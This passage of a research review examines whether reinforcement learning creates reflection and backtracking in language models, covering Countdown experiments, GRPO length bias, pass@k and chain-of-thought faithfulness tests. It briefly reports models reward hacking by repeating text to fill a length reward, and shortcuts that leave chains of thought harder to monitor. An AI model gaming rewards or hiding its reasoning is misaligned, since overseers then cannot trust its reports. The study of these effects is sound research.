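| Countdown | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

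The examples with no backtracks show only correct working, which makes them the control that Gandhi and colleagues lacked. On Countdown, adding one backtrack (a wrong turn and a recovery) raised accuracy by more than 20 points in all three models. Three backtracks were worse than none for both Qwen models. A newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, also did best with one backtrack.

Reinforcement learning probably taught Qwen-2.5-3B to backtrack more often than the one time shown in each example. Cai and colleagues list an average output of about 800 tokens for the model with the one-backtrack set, compared with about 110 with the zero-backtrack set. A Countdown solution with only one backtrack is far shorter than 800 tokens.

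On an easier task, inferring the rule that changes one row of coloured cells into another, all three models did best with no backtracks. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need examples with more backtracking. The Countdown results are consistent across models, but the Sudoku results are less reliable. Qwen-2.5-3B scored 14.4% on Sudoku with no backtracks but 0% with one and with ten. This pattern looks more like training runs that collapsed than a real effect of the number of backtracks.

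Qwen-2.5-3B learned to backtrack on Countdown without priming, but in a disorganised way. In a sample with the numbers 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8 and a target of 194, the model calculated that 14 × 2 + 45 + 17 + 8 is 98, moved on, and later repeated the same sum. It ended its chain of thought without a solution.

### One long search or many short attempts

A model that backtracks uses its computation on one long response. A model can instead sample many short responses independently and keep any that are right. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using the same amount of computation.

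Qin and colleagues trained very small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. One kind of model learned from the full written record of a solver's search, including its dead ends, while the other learned only from the correct path. At test time, the first kind wrote a single search of up to 4,096 tokens. The second wrote many separate solutions, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right (pass@k).

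On Countdown, independent samples won at every level of computation. On Sudoku, written search won.

Part of the reason is that long text takes more computation. A transformer compares each new token with every earlier token in the response, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. One response of 4,000 tokens takes about 8 million comparisons, while ten responses of 400 tokens take about 0.8 million in total.

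The model trained on search records also picked up bad habits from them. The solver that produced the records solved only 57% of the Countdown puzzles, and the model tended to struggle on the same ones. Making this model larger did not help, whereas the model trained only on correct paths improved with size and usually needed fewer than ten attempts. Qin and colleagues also found that the written search was too wordy. When they cut the last step of each search from the records, so that the model had to do that step without writing it out, the model caught up with independent sampling.

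Sudoku differs from Countdown mainly in the number of steps. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 or 60 empty cells. If a model gets each step right half the time, an independent attempt without corrections succeeds one time in 8 over three steps, but about one time in a million over 20. A model that notices each wrong step at once and redoes only that step would finish 20 steps in about 40 tries at single steps.

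To test this explanation, Qin and colleagues built a deeper version of Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers to make a given fifth number, then uses that number with three more to reach the target. The advantage of independent samples over written search shrank and sometimes reversed. They also made Sudoku easier by filling in ten more cells. This reduced the advantage of written search for the 38-million-parameter model, but the result for a smaller model was unclear.

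Independent sampling also depends on having a way to check answers. When Qin and colleagues scored only the most common Countdown answer, instead of counting a problem as solved if any sample was correct, drawing many samples worked about as well as drawing one. On problems whose answers are hard to check, a model that can find its own mistakes would be more useful than this comparison suggests.

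Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further on the same puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. After this training, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, well above the 57% of the solver it had imitated, and its pattern of mistakes became less like the solver's. The other model became much better at solving a puzzle in one attempt, succeeding a little over 40% of the time, but its samples became so similar that taking more of them hardly helped. *The Invisible Leash* found a similar loss of variety in a larger model.

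### Where the behaviours came from

The priming and pretraining experiments changed only what Llama had learned before reinforcement learning, and its final accuracy changed too. This is strong evidence that, in these small models, reinforcement learning built on habits the models already had. It also suppressed some habits, made others more frequent, and enabled Qin and colleagues' model to outperform the solver that had taught it to backtrack. None of these experiments explains why Qwen already had the habits, and two model families are too few to show how common such habits are.

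The accuracy results alone don't establish Gandhi and colleagues' suggestion that a model may need these behaviours to make good use of longer reasoning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models on Countdown, after tuning the settings for each one separately. Llama did better this time, reaching 35% to 39% with PPO and GRPO, while Qwen reached only 20% to 33%. The advantage that Gandhi and colleagues found for Qwen therefore depends on the model versions and settings used.

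Qiu and colleagues also tried evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to all of a model's parameters and moves towards the changes that score well. It brought Llama to 51.6% and Qwen to 60.5% without priming. Because the method changes the model before it writes anything, it relies less on the original model happening to produce rare behaviours. They do not report whether the trained models backtracked.

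The choice of puzzle also limits the conclusions. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) point out that the usual way of generating Countdown puzzles greatly favours easy ones. A random generator can produce the form A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one. Gandhi and colleagues followed earlier work that Park and colleagues criticise for this bias, and the bias may help explain why trial and error was enough for Gandhi's models and why written planning faded.

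Park and colleagues built a balanced set of puzzles and used GRPO to train Qwen models on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models also improved on puzzles with five and six numbers, and learned to use solution forms that the researchers had removed from the training puzzles. This suggests they learned reusable skills, not just a list of templates.

The models had most trouble with solutions such as A/(B − C/D), where the complicated part comes last. When the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave an answer whose main operation was division, it was right 77% of the time if the complicated part came first and 61% if it came last. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck, because the model has to commit to dividing before it has written what it will divide by. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, since a model can work out the last part in its chain of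 thought before it writes the answer. At seven billion parameters the gap narrowed to 83% versus 80%, so a planning weakness in models this small may be poor evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

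## Reflection before reinforcement learning and what base models already do

The Countdown experiments suggest that, in small models, reinforcement learning mostly builds on behaviors the base model already has. DeepSeek's claim that reflection emerged in R1-Zero concerns a model about 200 times larger. Testing that claim requires examining DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before reinforcement learning.

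People use "emergent" for at least three claims: that training produces a behaviour the base model never shows, that it makes a rare behaviour common, or that it combines existing abilities into a method the base model doesn't use. In the checking example, a behaviour with zero probability gets no gradient, so a wholly new behaviour could arise only as a side effect of other updates. By the same arithmetic, we should expect a rare behaviour to become common. New combinations are harder to judge, and most of the dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities is about them.

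### Reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template. The base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait", and sometimes proposed to verify the conditions of a problem. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it stopped, wrote that it was overthinking, started again, and gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. On a problem about sines, it wrote "Aha!" and soon afterwards wrote that its result looked messy.

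They counted a response as reflective only if it contained one of 15 phrases, such as "double-check" and "re-examine", and GPT-4o-mini also judged it reflective. They left out "wait", which DeepSeek had included in its word counts, because it too often appears without any reflection. Llama models tended to write "think again", while Qwen models more often used "double-check" and similar terms, which suggests that the phrases came from the text each family was trained on.

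R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, so in this case training made an existing behaviour more frequent. The "aha moment" transcript can't show that reinforcement learning created the behaviour, because the base model also produces such moments.

The prompt can also make a base model seem less able than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five mathematics tests with R1-Zero's template and 33.1% with the question alone. Reinforcement learning raised its average to about 40% with every prompt format tested. Training with R1-Zero's template therefore produced a gain of more than 30 points, but about 25 of those only brought the model back to its score without the template.

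Liu and colleagues also checked whether R1-Zero does better when it reflects. They took questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

This is weak evidence that reflection is useless. A model may reflect more often when its working has gone wrong, which would make the reflective responses less likely to be correct to begin with. R1-Zero also gets most MATH problems right, which leaves little room for improvement. But the result shows that the number of reflections is a poor measure of how much a model's reasoning has improved.

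### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

The growth in R1-Zero's responses was DeepSeek's other main sign of emerging reflection. Liu and colleagues argue that part of such growth may come from the training formula. In the version of GRPO they analyse, the program averages over the tokens of each response, which means dividing by the response's length $L_i$. While the model is still the one that wrote the response, the push from response $i$ is

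$$\frac{A_i}{L_i}\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{L_i}),$$

where $A_i$ is the response's advantage and $g_t$ is the change in the parameters that makes token $t$ likelier.

Suppose a response has already gone wrong beyond repair, and the model can either stop at 500 tokens or ramble on to 5,000. Let $w$ be the probability of rambling, controlled by one parameter through the sigmoid function. The expected push on that parameter is

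$$w(1-w)\,A\left(\frac{1}{5000} - \frac{1}{500}\right).$$

Without the division, both fractions would be 1 and the push would be zero, because both choices end in the same wrong answer. With it, the bracket is −0.0018. If 4 of 16 answers are right, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so the product is positive and training favours rambling. If the response is instead certain to be right, its advantage is +1.73, so the product is negative and training favours stopping early.

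These effects cancel if the model's internal state is the same during right and wrong answers, because the 4 right answers together carry as much weight as the 12 wrong ones. The bias therefore lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones only to the extent that this state differs.

It is uncertain whether R1-Zero's training had this bias. Liu and colleagues take the formula that divides by length from the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole response and doesn't divide by length, so taken literally it doesn't have the bias. But training code can differ from the published formula. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO, and all of them divided by length although PPO's formula does not.

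Their own measurements suggest that the bias was not the main reason R1-Zero's answers grew longer. On the MATH questions, the average right answer grew from 621 characters in V3-Base to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the bias should have shortened right answers. The comparison is rough, because the questions R1-Zero still gets wrong are mostly hard ones.

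In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version that drops the division by length and by the standard deviation. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under ordinary GRPO. The corrected version was about as accurate, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Ordinary GRPO's formula therefore caused some of the growth in length, though some of the growth was useful.

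### Base models that reflected less

V3-Base and the Qwen models reflected before any reinforcement learning, so a stronger test of emergence needs a base model that rarely reflects. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO, each on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and did not depend on format. They then used GPT-4o to look for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and enumeration (working through the possible cases).

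The clearest change came in Mistral-Small-24B, a base model. On a set of olympiad problems, the share of its responses that contained verification or backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50%. In one example, the trained model substituted its solution into the original expression, found that it failed, and tried again until it reached the right answer. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.6% to 49.6%.

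This result fits a rare behaviour becoming common just as well as it fits reflection emerging from scratch, which is how Zeng and colleagues describe it. A behaviour with a rate "near 0%" can still appear during training. They sampled eight responses to each problem, so one pass through 8,000 problems gives 64,000 responses, and a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% would appear in about 64 of them. The result still matters, because a person who read a few dozen of the base model's responses would probably have seen no reflection and would have badly underestimated what training would bring out.

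Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, got a less encouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. When they rewarded only right answers, its responses stayed short and showed no sign of search. They then changed the reward to

$$R = 0.8 \times [\text{answer is right}] - 0.2 \times \frac{C}{L},$$

where the bracket is 1 or 0, $L$ is the length of the response and $C$ is a constant. The second term makes short responses costly. With it, the model began to backtrack, verify and try alternative methods.

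| Model | Study | Reward | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zeng and colleagues | Right answer | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Zeng and colleagues | Right answer | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B | Zeng and colleagues | Right answer | Frequent from the start, little change |
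| Mistral-7B | Zeng and colleagues | Right answer | Stayed rare, and many responses turned into gibberish |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ye and colleagues | Right answer | No search |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ye and colleagues | Right answer and length | Backtracking and verification appeared |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ye and colleagues | Right answer | Search in mathematics but not in programming |

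The Llama results need not conflict. Zeng and colleagues trained the base model, and found that ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning made a model explore less and suppressed such behaviours later. Ye and colleagues also used PPO with a drift penalty at every token, which discourages long responses. They set $\lambda$ to 0.95, the setting at which PPO did badly in DeepSeek's test. Their result may therefore be due more to the training settings than to the limits of an outcome reward.

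The successful runs are a poor test of an outcome-only reward because their reward included a length term. The term also led to reward hacking, as models learned to repeat themselves to fill space. Even genuine checks could be redundant. When asked for the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4, the model trained with the length term correctly answered one half, then went over the problem again and confirmed the answer. The model trained without the term answered two ninths. The extra checks can't explain why only the first model was correct, because they came after it had reached the right answer.

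Ye and colleagues call a behaviour emergent if a model doesn't show it in ordinary step-by-step answers, without special prompting. They acknowledge that backtracking and self-correction appear in pretraining text, though less often than plain working. A behaviour can therefore count as emergent by their definition even if it was already present but rare, and then became common.

### What the base models had read

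If base models already reflect, they may have learned it from people, who often write "wait" and "let me check". They may also have learned it from other AI models. Science News reports that DeepSeek wrote that V3-Base's web data could have included output from OpenAI's or other companies' models, though DeepSeek had not added any on purpose. If that output contained long, self-correcting solutions, some of R1-Zero's reflection would have come from those models.

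Timing limits this possibility for V3-Base. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, only months after OpenAI announced o1, and OpenAI hid o1's original reasoning from users, so few long chains of thought from reasoning models were on the web by then. But ordinary chatbots had been writing step-by-step solutions, with occasional checks, since well before o1, so V3-Base could have learned some of its habits from their output.

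The Qwen models are more doubtful examples of untaught reflection. Zeng and colleagues attribute the models' early reflection to the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining data. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the mathematics models on questions joined to their answers, because these models answer questions best without a template. Such pretraining would be close to fine-tuning, even though the models are called base models.

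Liu and colleagues tried a similar treatment on Llama-3.2-3B. Reinforcement learning raised the original model's average score on five mathematics tests from 3.3% to 6.8%. After further pretraining on mathematical web pages, reinforcement learning raised the score from 6.0% to 14.8%. When the pretraining also included questions joined with their answers, the score rose from 0.1% to 20.7%. The version that scored lowest before reinforcement learning scored highest after it, so a base model's test score can be a poor guide to how well it will do after training.

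The problem has grown since R1 came out. DeepSeek published R1's chains of thought along with the model, and other developers have trained on such text, so a recent base model that reflects may simply have learned to do so from R1's outputs. To rule this out, researchers now need to run experiments on models whose training text they control.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Reflection is a matter of style, so a model could reflect more without being able to solve anything new. To test for new abilities, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

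Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does nearly three times as well as the base model on a single attempt, which is what most users care about. But given enough attempts, the base model overtakes it because the base model still occasionally solves B.

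Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had undergone reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed few attempts, but the starting models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version solved. According to a presentation by Yue and colleagues, the paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

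Yue and colleagues also tracked one reinforcement learning run, in which accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1's solutions did better than its base model at every $k$. They conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning only makes existing ones more reliable.

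One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from a grade-school test and for five of six from AIME, leaving out one unclear AIME case. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

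Their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths has weaker support. Using 16 solutions to each of two problems, they found that the trained model's solutions were highly predictable to its base model. But this measure averages over tokens. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one decisive step that the base model would take once in a million tries changes the average by only about 1.4%. A solution can therefore score as highly predictable even if the base model would almost never produce its key idea.

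Zeng and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Mistral-Small-24B. On AIME and another contest, the trained version stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every $k$ up to 128. Yue and colleagues tested several of the Qwen and Llama models from *SimpleRL-Zoo* but not this one. The difference may be that Mistral's base model hardly reflected, so it had more room to improve. The base model might also have overtaken the trained one at some higher $k$.

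A base model that needs hundreds of attempts to solve a problem can't solve it in practice, unless something can pick out the right attempt. Even a very large improvement in reliability leaves pass@k unchanged if the base model would already have succeeded within k attempts. But if a trained model solves problems that its base model can't solve in thousands of attempts, training did more than make complete solutions more frequent.

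### Longer training and partial credit

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result, and the ProRL method was designed to find out. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that ordinary training tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model comes to dominate. ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically updates the reference model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

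*ProRL* reports that after long training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says the gains were in tasks where the base model did badly, specifically puzzles about letters arranged on a grid. It adds that such training uses a large mixture of problems, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

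Sun and colleagues therefore built problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Their main test came from Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language and new puzzles for the game. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%.

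Rewarding only fully correct programs taught the model nothing, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After about 100 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely, but some attempts now succeeded. They switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

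This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from almost no success to near-perfect accuracy without any worked solutions to imitate. The partial credit still depended only on the finished program, so it was not a process reward. But it gave the model more guidance than R1-Zero's right-or-wrong reward could have.

The strongest recent evidence for Yue and colleagues' view comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and allowed them up to 256 attempts at each problem. Ordinary training with an outcome reward lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, so the limit Yue and colleagues reported still held at this scale.

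They then exceeded this limit by adding a few demonstrations from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the edge of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions, and resumed reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The gain is striking for so few demonstrations, but it can't be credited to the outcome reward alone.

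### Combining old skills

Even a new strategy may be made of familiar parts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning teaches new skills by combining ones the model already has. If a model can apply a function $f$ and a function $g$ separately, training can teach it to apply one to the result of the other. The ability also carried over to a second task on which the model had never practised combinations, provided that it already had that task's basic skills. They saw neither effect when they trained on the same data by next-token prediction.

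Other researchers found that models do not automatically learn to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of mathematical skills separately, often scoring above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills was not reliably enough for combined tasks. This helps explain the failures in *OMEGA*, since a model rewarded for each skill alone gets no reward for passing a result from one to the next.

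Once a model has begun to combine skills, training with an outcome reward seems to extend that ability well. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A four-billion-parameter model trained on pairs reached 69% accuracy on these chains, compared with 40% when trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

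*Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to solve several kinds of algebra problem, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chains of three to five problems. The models improved substantially if their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise they didn't improve at all, even though they could solve each part. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that a model that has never chained two problems almost never gets a chain of three right, so there is almost no success to reinforce. Starting the training with shorter chains might avoid this.

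The most convincing case of a new combination comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything in its training data. The language has 20 symbols and rules for rewriting them, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The training text applied one rule at a time, in no particular direction.

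In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the symbol in the right format and 0 otherwise, and nobody checked whether its steps were valid. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take more than 256 tokens, so the model could succeed only by finding shortcuts, which might be legitimate or might break the rules.

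The model learned valid shortcuts that merge several rules into one step. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can go straight from "bae" to "a". These merged steps became common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about 12,500. Later the model also learned to apply separate rules at the same time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model solved many within 16 attempts.

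A second model, trained only to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then levelled off, and far more of its shortcuts were invalid. Imitation copies every step of a successful attempt, including mistakes that didn't prevent success. GRPO also learns from failures, so it makes a step less likely if it is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

Merged steps appeared reliably only if the pretraining text often showed several shrinking steps in a row. Text with the same total number of shrinking steps, but fewer in succession, didn't produce them reliably. The base model therefore needed training on short procedures as well as on the individual rules.

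Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main test by having Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. They first fine-tuned the model to remove one component at a time. After reinforcement learning, it was tested on 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, from easiest to hardest, within 16 attempts per circuit. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any of these circuits in 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one valid merged step. The trained model also correctly used a kind of merged step that training had never required, on seven of the nine circuits where it applied.

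These merged steps leave out intermediate work that the base model would have written down. The length limit rewarded this omission, which is one of the ways OpenAI warned that training could make chains of thought harder to monitor. The merged steps would not have been predictable from a list of the base model's habits, although the list would have included their parts.

Nobody has shown a comparable new combination in R1-Zero. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step with a program because their languages have exact rules, whereas R1-Zero reasons in English and Chinese. In 2026, OpenAI's models solved open mathematical problems whose answers were not in any training text, but OpenAI has not published how often the base models would have found the same solutions.

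## Tests of whether written checks and plans determine the answer

A model can write "let me verify", restate its last line, and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Comparing responses with and without reflection, as Liu and colleagues did for R1-Zero, can't show whether the reflection helped. In stronger tests, researchers have tracked the answer through each round of reflection, or changed something and checked whether the answer changed too. These changes include cutting the reasoning short, deleting or replacing single steps, and altering the activity inside the network.

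### Cutting the reasoning short

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports the broadest test of outcome-only training. The team used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 kinds of problem from the ReasoningGym collection. The model already followed instructions but had not been specially trained in reasoning.

They used two measures. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is about whether the model needs its own text. The researchers stop the model after the first $k$ tokens of its reasoning and make it answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it gives the answer it would eventually have given, and $p_T$ the same probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

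$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. If a model would give its final answer 90% of the time at every point before the end and 95% of the time at the end, its CIR is about 0.007. If the probability stays at 5% for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 95%, its CIR is about 0.36.

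Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could follow the text. A program removes the answer from the reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini then tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two attempts agree. This standard is lenient because reasoning that skips steps can still pass.

During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answers on those tasks were largely determined before it wrote any reasoning.

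The team then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, training without reasoning gave about 5 points higher accuracy on average. Where at least one measure had ended high, training with reasoning was ahead by 18 points. This control tests the need for reasoning without interrupting the model at odd places.

The decline has the same cause as the weak reward for checking on easy problems. Once the model can answer directly, informative text no longer earns more reward than empty text. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama-3.2-3B model's entire chain of thought ended up being "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

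Hard mathematics gave the opposite result. On the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 ReasoningGym tasks, both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. R1-Zero learned mostly from difficult problems, so its reasoning may well have become more important to its answers as it trained. However, these experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and limited their reasoning to 1,024 tokens.

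One of the team's two remedies was to fine-tune the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where both CIR and SR had ended near zero. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy had levelled off at around 30% without the examples, and larger sets of examples raised it to between 50% and 63%.

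The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one raised both and left accuracy about the same, so the model had not needed to write uninformative reasoning to score well. Such a reward no longer depends only on the final answer, though, and a model could raise its CIR just by delaying the decisive calculation until late in the text.

### Replacing a sentence

Forcing the model to answer early misses the influence of a sentence near the start that determines what the model does for the next page. An answer forced right after that sentence will be no better than one forced right before it, because the model has not done the work yet.

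In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how a sentence in a model's response affected the final answer. They removed the sentence, had the model continue from that point 100 times, and kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the one removed. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. The model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They used one right and one wrong response to each of ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

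Sentences that performed calculations had the largest effect on the answer when the model had to answer immediately. When it could continue reasoning, the largest effects came from sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked. The calculations mattered less than they seemed to because an earlier sentence had often made them nearly inevitable.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 needs only three bits (110). The chance that the model will reach the right answer drops from sentence to sentence until sentence 13, where it proposes converting the number to decimal. The chance then rises sharply, before the model has converted anything. The decimal value is 419,430, which takes 19 bits. The model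 notices the conflict with its earlier 20, rechecks both the conversion and the bit count, and eventually finds its mistake.

In this response, the plan did more than the checks, most of which came after the model had already reached 19.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's access to one sentence of a response at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the binary problem, this linked the decision to recheck the 20 to the discovery of the conflict 31 sentences later and to the explanation of the mistake at the end. Across all 20 responses, the links found by blocking and by resampling agreed only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.20. Blocking also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training, so the blocking results call for some caution.

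*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) intervenes on the model's parameters and scores a step by how much the model's confidence in its answer changes.

Most steps look unnecessary when tested by deletion. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions from five reasoning models and cut each one off at the point where the model could already answer. They then deleted steps for as long as the model still answered correctly at least four times in five and the remaining text stayed reasonably natural. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps were enough. Deleting steps in random order worked almost as well, leaving 22% to 33%.

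A step may have helped the model find the solution even if the finished solution doesn't need it. A failed attempt can lead a model to a better method, and once that method is written down, the answer no longer depends on the failed attempt. Deleting steps therefore tends to underestimate the effect of backtracking, but resampling can detect it.

### Reflection after the first answer

Bogdan and colleagues left out everything a model wrote after it had settled on an answer. Much of the visible double-checking comes after that point and rarely changes the answer.

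In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every place where a solution stated a candidate answer, and human raters judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

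More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These percentages make reflection look weaker than it is, because a check can't correct an answer that is already right. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and one check per problem raises this to 83%. Then 80% of the checks had nothing to correct, but checking still fixed a net 3 of every 20 wrong answers. The more damaging finding is that the models produced more candidate answers on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the reverse of what an efficient checker would do.

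Kang and colleagues also tested what a model learns from examples of reflection. They cut solutions off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the most reflection were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the least. Nearly all of this gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers, and later reflection added only 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suspect that repeated checking exposes a model to more ways of solving the same problem. That would also help explain why examples of backtracking prepared models so well for Countdown.

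Their count leaves out mistakes that a model catches before its first answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined checks on single steps and found that those ending in an explicit correction raised the share of correct steps from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps contributed to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the original steps.

### Changes of strategy

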